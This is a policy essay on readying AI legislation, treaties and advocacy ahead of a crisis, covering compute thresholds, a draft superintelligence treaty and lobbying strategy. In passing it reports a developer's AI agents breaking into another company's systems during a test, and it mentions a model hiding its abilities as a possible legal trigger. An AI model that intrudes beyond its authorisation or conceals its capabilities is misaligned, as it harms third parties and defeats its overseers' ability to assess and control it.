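Definitions and thresholds go out of date fastest. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that this cost threshold was more or less obsolete by January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That excludes earlier research and failed attempts, but R1 also fell far below the bill's other threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International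 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, put R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 operations, one twenty-fifth of that threshold.

They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a bill's threshold of 10^26 operations will have to be lowered after three years to 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, to cover equally capable models.

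Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model", because it can update the definition faster than a legislature can. Early versions of SB 1047 did something similar, and its sponsors probably added the cost figure to reassure small companies. But agencies can also be slow. Congress let officials decide who had to report under the 2022 cyber law, and by November 2026 nobody was required to report under it.

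The draft treaty avoids both problems. Its thresholds are in the text, so they apply from the first day. The head of its technical body can change them immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. A bill could likewise set initial thresholds and let an agency change them temporarily while it completes the usual public consultation.

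Defining AI is a different problem, because a definition can be too broad or too narrow. *An International Agreement* (2025) concedes in the notes to its full text that its definition may be broad enough to include spellcheckers. But a definition limited to machine learning might encourage developers to look for a method that falls outside it. The draft therefore relies mainly on the amount of computing hardware, whatever its owner calls the software. The European Union's AI Act has a related problem because it regulates models rather than the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

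A bill that waits several years may also pass under a president who dislikes it. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends giving people a way around an uncooperative department. Its example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill to protect employees who report AI dangers. If the Department of Labor has not ruled on a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the employee can take it to a federal court. A hostile department could still hastily reject the complaint before the deadline, but it would have to state its position publicly.

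Drafters can keep some parts of a bill from going out of date by counting every deadline from the day the bill becomes law. An expiry date works better if an independent audit is due some months before it.

### One clause for two events

Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements with a fixed core and parts that governments can change to suit the crisis, such as the sector, the institutions and the people covered. Chatham House also wants these agreements to use existing enforcement bodies where possible. The same design works for a bill. An invented reporting clause might read as follows, with the changeable parts in italics:

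> A *responsible party* that learns of a *covered incident* must report it to the *agency* by the *deadline* and keep the *evidence* for one year. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The table shows the clause filled in for an event like the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and for a hypothetical attack on a port.

| Changeable part | A developer's agents break into another company | A gang uses a downloaded model to close a port |
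|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The developer | The port operator |
| Covered incident | A model enters another organisation's computers without permission, including during a test | A computer attack stops cargo for 12 hours, whether or not anyone suspects AI |
| Agency | The Commerce Department's AI testing office | The federal cybersecurity agency |
| Deadline | Five days | Two days |
| Evidence | The agents' instructions and activity logs | The malicious software and copies of the affected disks |

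The deadlines come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). A drafter could also borrow California's 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

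The port operator's duty applies whether or not anyone has established that AI carried out the attack. If the operator had to report only attacks by AI, it could wait until investigators had identified the cause, and by then the software might be gone. The port version might also become shorter once the 2022 cyber law takes effect, because many ports may already have to report such attacks and Congress would need to add only the duty to preserve evidence.

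A mistake in the fixed core affects every version. If the drafter had copied the exemption for structured testing from the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the first version might not have covered the breach it was written for. Changing the agency can also send the bill to a different committee, so the group needs possible sponsors on both committees. The port version would probably meet more opposition because it covers many more businesses.

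For treaties, Chatham House suggests agreeing on the main obligations early and leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments are ready to adopt the text. This lets a government help draft the treaty without promising to sign it, but it postpones the hardest arguments, which held up the Kigali Amendment for seven years.

### An agenda for a financial crash

Some groups prepare a list of measures for one scenario before they draft any bills. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), for example, lists measures for Congress to take if AI investment collapses.

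 Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre in Tennessee.

He expects a crash because spending on AI far exceeds the income from it. Analysts at J.P. Morgan expect $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and estimate that the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $17 billion in revenue in 2025. Their revenues have grown quickly since, and Anthropic alone was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion by March 2026, but the gap was still very large.

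Ramzanali also worries about circular financing, in which a chip or cloud company invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on the investor's products. If one company fails, its suppliers lose both a customer and the value of their shares. He proposes eight groups of measures:

- restricting the kinds of financing that caused the crash
- prosecuting fraud
- turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud service
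- paying for AI research that companies stop funding
- protecting workers, including through wider unemployment insurance
- separating the ownership of AI models from that of data centres
- regulating large digital companies like utilities, under a new agency
- banning business models based on surveillance, such as personalised advertising

Some of these proposals depend on what happens. Congress would ban circular investments, for example, only if they had helped cause the crash. Others are older proposals that a crash might make easier to pass, and members of Congress have already introduced bills on surveillance-based advertising, prices and wages. None of the eight headings covers tests for dangerous models, so a safety group that expected a crash would need its own proposal for the new agency.

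Ramzanali's main historical example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. He argues that Congress assembled it too quickly for a proper debate, and that the largest banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis. Haste only partly explains this result, because President Obama signed the act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, and the banks had plenty of time to lobby. A prepared agenda might have helped reformers start sooner, but it would not have removed the banks' opposition.

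An agenda takes less work than a set of bills and is easier to revise, but someone still has to turn it into law. Ramzanali accepts that Congress would do better to adopt his measures before a crash, but thinks the political will is lacking.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The treaty by Scher and colleagues is at the other extreme, with 15 articles and notes on the precedent for each. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI published the draft in November 2025. Its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of both chambers of Congress had asked which specific proposals would help.

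The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries could join. Each would promise not to build superintelligence, which the text defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the treaty sets limits well below the current frontier:

- Above 10^22 operations, a developer must report a training run in advance and let inspectors monitor it.
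- Above 10^23 operations, further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Above 10^24 operations, all training is illegal.

Companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The treaty would prohibit training even at a tenth of that scale, though people could keep using existing models.

Verification would depend on tracking chips, which are easier to find than software. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Inspectors would also watch the factories that make AI chips and track their sales. A country that suspected cheating could request an inspection at short notice, and both leading powers would keep using their own intelligence services.

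The hardware limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be practical. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take two years to reach 10^24 at full speed, and longer in real training. The limit gives less protection against further training of existing models, because the same chips could reach 10^23 operations in about 73 days at full speed, or five months at half speed. The treaty would have to rely more on whistleblowers and intelligence for this kind of training.

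The treaty also restricts research that would make AI much more capable or make monitoring harder. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on a site where someone was developing superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not build superintelligence afterwards.

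Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. MIRI says this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change that. It doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. The United States and China might begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could check.

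Those first steps may be the most useful part of the plan for anyone preparing for a policy window. A warning shot might lead the two governments to exchange notifications, as Chernobyl led countries to do for nuclear accidents. Getting them to halt further training in their most advanced AI projects and admit each other's inspectors would require a much greater change. Winter and Bullock, who oppose a ban, see no realistic chance of one in the near future.

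Critics can also object that chip tracking, oversight of AI training and checks on researchers would suit an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but consider it smaller than the risk of a few people controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and that inspections could expose secrets.

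The treaty could become obsolete too. Its drafters think it would work if governments adopted it now, but less hardware-intensive methods could defeat its monitoring. Chips will also spread to more places and become harder to find.

Other drafts compete with it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development two years earlier and observed that few people had tried to write concrete text. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes draft treaty language for nearly the opposite approach, in which countries would build advanced AI together through a body modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. After a shock, diplomats could therefore find prepared text for either approach.

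### Powers that are ready before the event

A government that already has the necessary authority does not have to wait for a bill or treaty. Winter and Bullock call their version of this idea "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid strict rules on AI for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate it later. They argue that powerful AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, and that building a competent agency takes years.

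Most of the powers they recommend concern information. Developers would have to report safety results to the government and publish the less sensitive material, and the law would protect employees who disclosed dangers. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed but never completed would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. They would also establish the American AI testing office in law and create a reserve of private experts for emergencies.

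The plan leaves out a large expansion of emergency powers, although many people who work on AI safety have wanted one. Winter and Bullock left it out because a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, in which officials appeared to them to be abusing wartime and national security powers to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, a government might need the power to remove a company from military supply chains or make it change a model.

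Critics of even the milder plan say that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot rule out abuse, but argues that companies may be better off with a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action, because the alternative could be a hasty, clumsy law. Reporting duties are also harder to abuse than a power to close a company, although they could become a burden if officials kept adding to them.

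Chatham House is more willing to give governments emergency powers. It proposes powers that take effect automatically when stated conditions are met and let officials demand data quickly and temporarily restrict an AI system's operation. Courts and transparency rules would limit their use.

China has gone further in fitting AI into an existing emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers to monitor and prevent. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

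A national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under them, companies should prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when an incident occurs and review their response afterwards.

The plans have gaps despite this structure. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, while measures to prevent a catastrophe during research and development remain underdeveloped. The rules requiring registration and safety assessments apply to services offered to the public, so they might not cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

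Zhang and colleagues would fill the gap by requiring developers to adopt frontier safety policies. Each developer would state which dangerous abilities it tests for, what results would cause concern and how it would respond. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might promise not to release it without stronger safeguards. Many leading AI companies elsewhere already publish such policies, and California requires large developers to follow theirs.

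### Standing powers or shelved bills

Standing powers are faster, as the 2021 pipeline directives and the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models showed. But the restriction relied on a power designed for something else, so companies did not know what would satisfy the officials.

A bill kept in draft cannot be abused, and critics have time to find its faults. It can also be more precise than an older power that was not written for AI. However, its supporters still need votes after the event, and its numbers may be out of date by then. Someone has to revise it, perhaps once a year and after each important new model.

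Congress could instead pass a conditional law before a crisis, whose duties begin only when a stated event happens. Legislators would debate it calmly and would not have to vote again in an emergency. Choosing the condition is difficult. A threshold of deaths or financial losses is fairly clear, but it allows action only after the harm. A condition such as a model hiding its abilities could be met earlier, but officials would have to judge whether the model had done so, which would give them more room to misuse the power or refuse to use it.

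Powers to collect information are the easiest to justify in advance, because they help in almost any crisis and do limited damage if officials misuse them. A power to shut down a model needs tighter limits. A shutdown order could lapse after 30 days unless a court approves it, and the company could have the right to an urgent hearing. Permanent restrictions on what companies may build are better suited to a bill kept in reserve, because they require the most public consent and usually don't need to take effect within hours.

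### Whether legislatures adopt prewritten text

Most evidence on prewritten laws comes from American states, where interest groups have long circulated model bills. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published an investigation that used computers to compare nearly a million state bills with known models. They found that legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from models in the previous eight years, and that more than 2,100 of these had become law.

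Legislators do use other people's text. The count of copied bills does not show how much drafting in advance helps, because it leaves out model bills that nobody introduced. About one in five of the copied bills passed, which may be no better than the rate for ordinary state bills. Their sponsors may also have chosen subjects that already had support.

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied which state legislators copy model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which companies and mostly conservative legislators agree on the text. Legislators relied on ALEC's text more when they had little time or staff to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. Model bills therefore seem to work partly as free research for legislators who lack the resources to do it themselves.

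By that reasoning, a prepared AI bill is more likely to pass nearly unchanged in a state with a part-time legislature than in Congress or California, where professional staff will rewrite it. Demand for such help is probably growing, because a small legislative staff cannot study so many proposals on a technical subject. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150.

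This is also why critics object to model bills. Voters see the name of the legislator who introduced a bill, but not necessarily the company or campaign that wrote it. The 2019 investigation cited "asbestos transparency" bills, which sounded helpful to people made ill by asbestos. Businesses had promoted them to make it harder for victims to win compensation. A legislator without expert staff may miss such a problem, especially in a crisis, when there is even less time to look.

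Defenders reply that legislators have always needed outside help with technical subjects, and that the remedy is to disclose who provided it. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, publishes its drafts and the names of its drafting committee members. The commission wrote the Uniform Commercial Code with the American Law Institute, and every state has adopted all or most of it, although adoption took more than 20 years.

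Disclosing who wrote a draft bill lets opponents attack the author instead of the text. Several large companies left ALEC in 2012 after the killing of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager in Florida, drew attention to its model law on self-defence. But secrecy is risky too, because software can now match a bill to its source within minutes. If an AI safety group names itself and its funders on a draft, the bill's sponsor will have fewer surprises to explain later.

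Legislators also need someone independent to check the text. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose from 1972 until it cut the office's funding in 1995. Asterisk proposes restoring it or creating a modern replacement, an idea with support in both parties. Its staff could examine prepared AI bills before a crisis and publish what they found, including who wrote each one.

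## Building contacts and planning the first days

In July 2026, House members introduced two AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In 2008, the Treasury sent Congress its bank rescue plan five days after Lehman Brothers failed. A group with a finished bill but no sponsor is unlikely to find a sponsor that quickly by writing to strangers. Before the event, it has to meet the people it will need and decide who will do what when the news breaks.

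### Whom a preparer needs to know

Most of the useful contacts in Congress are staff. A member's legislative assistant follows a few subjects and advises on which bills to sponsor. Each party has its own committee staff, who write and revise the text the committee votes on. Each chamber has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers put members' ideas into legal language. These lawyers work only for members and committees, so an outside group needs a friendly congressional office to submit its draft to them.

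| Contact | How they can help in a crisis | What to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative assistants to likely sponsors | Persuade the member to introduce the bill | Explain the draft and find out what the member dislikes |
| Committee staff of both parties | Add the text to a bill that is already moving | Send them a short version written as an amendment |
| Legislative counsel | Correct the legal drafting | Ask a friendly office to submit the text |
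| Agency officials | Use powers they already have | Learn what those powers are and who decides |
| Technical experts | Confirm or correct early reports | Agree who will answer the phone, and on which subjects |
| Journalists | Tell the public what is known | Give them accurate background, even when it is inconvenient |
| Allied groups | Reach offices the group does not know | Agree on the minimum that everyone will ask for |

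A bill is safer with a sponsor from each party. Likely sponsors are easier to find than they were a few years ago, because many members of Congress have taken public positions. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of legislators from both parties were promoting AI proposals in September 2026. The FRONTIER Act had four co-sponsors that month besides its two authors, according to WLRN.

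Technical experts may be the contacts that legislators lack most. In the same article, a policy adviser discussing Jacob Coxon's warning said that most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher before. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the warning by inviting colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks the following week. A group could introduce legislators to experts in a quiet month and give their offices a short list of experts, with the subjects each knows well and any ties to AI companies.

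gabsherm suggests circulating a clear description of the problem as well as the bill. Otherwise industry's talking points or oversimplified news reports may become the accepted explanation before anyone reads the proposal.

### What gets a meeting

Legislators tend to give their limited time to people who can offer electoral support, including campaign money, or useful information about policy, according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of lobbying for foreign clients.

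The best evidence on the effect of money comes from an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted co-sponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local members of the group, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called these people donors, while the emails to the other 127 called them constituents but were otherwise the same.

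| Who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Anyone at or above legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made a large difference to who attended. Members or their chiefs of staff met the group in 8 of the 64 "donor" offices and in 3 of the 127 others. The word made little difference to whether an office agreed to a meeting, and the gap in the last row could easily be chance.

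These are small numbers, and all the offices belonged to one party. The emails did not say that anyone had donated to the member, so the experiment may understate the effect of a large direct donation. It also provides almost no evidence about votes. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, and the share who did so was the same in both groups.

The last row is fairly encouraging for an organisation without donors. CREDO sent each office no more than two emails and got a meeting with over 40 per cent of the offices whose staff thought they were dealing with ordinary constituents. Most of these meetings were with a district director or a legislative assistant, who is often the right person to brief about a bill.

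*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an early first-hand account, describes a similar welcome. Staff were busy and knew little about AI, but were grateful to have someone answer basic questions. Some introduced the visitor to colleagues or shared work their offices were drafting, and the meetings led to introductions to two members of Congress.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, has published the most detailed record of AI advocates building contacts from nothing. It started approaching British politicians in late 2024, mostly by writing to people it did not know.

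García Martínez, one of its advisers, describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She began by looking for politicians already interested in AI, but this was slow, and writing to everyone worked better than she expected. She kept following up with people who did not reply, and some thanked her for it. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleague might want a briefing.

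García Martínez found that 80 to 85 per cent of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, so a 45-minute briefing gave MPs information their own staff could not. She opened with a 2023 statement in which leading scientists and the heads of AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, then showed the list of signatories. She also brought newspaper articles, which politicians often asked to keep.

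Politicians are usually polite, so García Martínez judged a meeting by what they did afterwards, such as making an introduction, sponsoring an event or supporting the campaign in public. About one in three publicly supported the campaign.

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that by 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings. Roughly 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a briefing, up from one in three in the earlier account. The pitch may have improved, a growing list of supporters may have reassured newcomers, or the two accounts may count differently.

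The campaign has spread to other countries. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that the campaign had briefed 279 legislators and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. It also credits ControlAI's work with a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament.

Outsiders can check some of this. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign's main web page, links to its supporters and to press coverage. Parliament publishes its debates, including two in the House of Lords that ControlAI counts among its results. The number of meetings is harder to confirm because MPs do not have to disclose them. The assessment by lgonza states that it is not independent. It was written by members of a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on a draft.

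Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have backed regulation without a briefing, since politicians who accept a meeting may already be worried. Signing is also a much weaker commitment than voting. In the assessment's comparison with eight other British campaigns, ControlAI recruited politicians unusually fast, at about 94 a year against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign. But Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which had far more staff, ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI had not yet got a law passed.

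ControlAI helped draft an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed on 18 March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face breach. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. ControlAI's next useful contacts were probably ministers and their officials, because the amendment would need the government's support.

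### What American charities may do

An American charity can lobby, but only within limits. Under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase the law does not define. Most charities can choose a clearer test that limits their spending instead. Each year they may spend on lobbying:

- 20 per cent of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable purposes
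- 15 per cent of the next $500,000
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000
- 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million for lobbying

A charity that spends $3 million a year could therefore spend up to $300,000 of it on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $75,000). It may use no more than a quarter of that limit, $75,000, to urge the public to contact legislators.

Asking a congressional office to sponsor a prepared bill counts as lobbying even if nobody has introduced the bill yet. Lobbying does not include explaining how a breach happened without taking a position on legislation, giving advice that a committee has requested in writing, or asking an agency to use a power it already has. A charity could therefore explain such issues to many offices before a crisis without using its lobbying allowance, and save most of the allowance for the weeks when a bill might pass. If it has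 not yet chosen the spending test, it can do so at any point in its tax year, and the choice covers the whole year.

Charities may not support or oppose candidates, so they need particular care when a crisis falls just before an election, as Coxon's resignation did. Organisations under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without a spending limit, but their donors cannot deduct gifts as charitable contributions. Some advocates run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). Separate rules require organisations to register when their staff lobby regularly, so it makes sense for a lawyer to review the plan before anyone needs it.

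### Kasten's memo

Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, published a memo in July 2026 arguing that AI organisations were not ready for the moment when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in politics. He compared that moment to February 2020, just before COVID-19 took over public life. He had asked people who expected such a moment within two or three years what they would do. They typically said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew.

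Kasten thinks policymakers have no time to develop new ideas in a crisis and fall back on what they already know. Ben Bernanke, for example, had spent years studying financial panics before he had to deal with one in 2008. Kasten therefore wants every AI organisation to write a plan for the one to three crises it considers most likely, with specific tasks that staff can start at once. He wants these plans updated at least twice a year. He expects most organisations to guess the wrong crisis but thinks an imperfect plan is better than none.

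The memo includes a sample checklist, which Kasten says works best for people who already know the relevant officials, their staff and even their staff's staff. He suggests working backwards from the checklist by asking what the organisation would wish it had already done. For example, if one task is to call a committee's staff and nobody in the organisation has met them, it should arrange a meeting this month.

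Kasten wrote the memo for an event early in 2026. When he published it, he said some people had told him that planning based on it was very helpful in responding to the Hugging Face breach. This is his own account, and he does not name the groups involved or describe what they did differently. He also admits that he had not finished a plan for his own job.

### A sample plan

The plan below is an illustration for an invented group with six staff and two prepared bills.

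| Time | Task | Result needed before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–4 | **Verify.** One person collects original statements, and another calls two technical experts. | A short note on what is known, who says so and what is still uncertain |
| Hours 4–12 | **Decide.** The director and two colleagues apply the rule for not acting. | A written decision to act, wait or stay out |
| Hours 12–24 | **Call.** Staff phone ten offices and two agencies, offering facts before proposals. | Each office knows whom to ring with questions |
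| Days 2–3 | **Release the text.** The group updates its numbers, sends the bill to likely sponsors and then publishes it. | A sponsor accepts, or everyone on the list has declined |
| Days 4–14 | **Find a vehicle.** Staff look for a moving bill and ask what its managers would accept. | A named bill and its deadline |
| Weeks 3–12 | **Follow up.** The group suggests witnesses, recruits co-sponsors and corrects its account as investigators learn more. | A vote, or a decision to keep the bill for later |

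Every task should have a deputy assigned to it, because a crisis may come during a holiday. The group should also decide beforehand which proposals it would oppose. For example, some safety advocates expect that a wave of attacks using a freely downloadable model would lead politicians to ban such models. If the group hasn't agreed on its view of a ban by then, it will have to do so while reporters wait for an answer.

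If the group had followed this plan after the July breach, it would have moved through the early steps quickly. OpenAI had admitted what happened, so verification was easy. The group might have learned from its calls that two House bills were about to appear, and it could then have changed its aim. A one-paragraph amendment removing the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for structured testing could have been more useful than a third bill.

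Congress usually leaves Washington in August, so the group would have had to meet members in their districts that month, as CREDO's supporters did. The House returned with little time left before the election, which made the year-end defence bill a more realistic vehicle than a standalone bill.

The plan should not end after three months just because nothing has passed. The cyber reporting law passed 15 months after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack. Roosevelt's New Deal began more than three years after the 1929 stock market crash, once an election had changed who was in charge.

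Even groups with good plans can get in one another's way by calling the same few staff. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a humanitarian aid worker, points to the cluster system that aid agencies adopted after their poor response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The system gives each kind of aid, such as shelter or clean water, a lead organisation. AI groups could similarly agree that one will check technical claims for everyone and another will deal with a particular committee.

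### When not to act

A group that announces an AI disaster and turns out to be wrong will find it harder to get its next call returned. It may also damage other groups, because a busy legislative assistant may not distinguish between them. A simple rule is to make no public demands unless all of these are true:

- The organisation responsible, the victim or a government body has confirmed the main facts, or two experts with no stake in the matter have examined the evidence.
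- One of the group's prepared measures would have made a difference to this event.
- At least one office with some power over the outcome wants to see a proposal.

If any of them is missing, the group answers questions, says what it does not know, and checks again after three days. If it has already told people something false, it corrects the mistake the same day with everyone it called.

A short wait is often worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an early report that AI caused a blackout has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Acting at once brings 10 points of benefit if the report is right and loses 5 points of credibility if it is wrong, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Waiting a day for confirmation avoids the mistake but loses a fifth of the benefit, so its expected value is higher, at 0.5 × 8 = 4. If the report is 90 per cent likely to be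 right, however, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting only 7.2.

Kasten worries about false alarms too, and warns that a group that raises one makes things worse for everyone else. But he thinks this fear will make most groups start later than they should. Requiring someone to make and record a decision within 12 hours helps with both problems. Private calls also carry less risk than public statements, because a group can tell a committee's staff that it is checking a report without claiming that the report is true.

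### What undoes the preparation

Contacts go out of date faster than draft bills because congressional staff change jobs often. Many legislative assistants leave within a few years, taking what they learned with them. A group should know at least two people in each important office and introduce itself again whenever one of them leaves. It also needs to keep notes on its meetings, since its own staff leave too.

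A change of majority can undo years of work at once. After Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, committee staff who had served the minority were about to gain control of the agenda, and groups that had courted only Republican chairmen had to start again. In Britain, the Conservative Environment Network had built a caucus of more than 130 MPs over many years, but lgonza reports that only 49 remained after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024.

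Industry can also hold many more meetings than a small group can. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and AI companies or their supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. The comparison is slightly unfair because ControlAI mainly approached backbenchers, and ministers have good reasons to meet companies. Still, in a crisis a minister is likely to call someone they already know, who will often work for a company. A small group can't match industry's access everywhere, so it might concentrate on the few offices that would handle its bill.

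Allies often disagree about what to ask for. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence, pause the training of advanced models and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, notes that these are separate requests and that the pause would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which considers the bill unlikely to pass. A group that wants only incident reporting may fear that such a bill will put off Republicans, while supporters of a ban may think that a reporting law lets Congress claim it has solved the problem.

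Safety advocates disagree about a law that would limit the release of models but not their training. Some think it would hide the most dangerous systems from outside researchers. Others would welcome it because it would lower AI companies' revenue and so reduce investment in AI.

Groups can work together without resolving these arguments, but they need to know which demands they share before a crisis. The advocacy groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 agreed on minimum terms, but their letter arrived eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach and shortly before the talks stalled.
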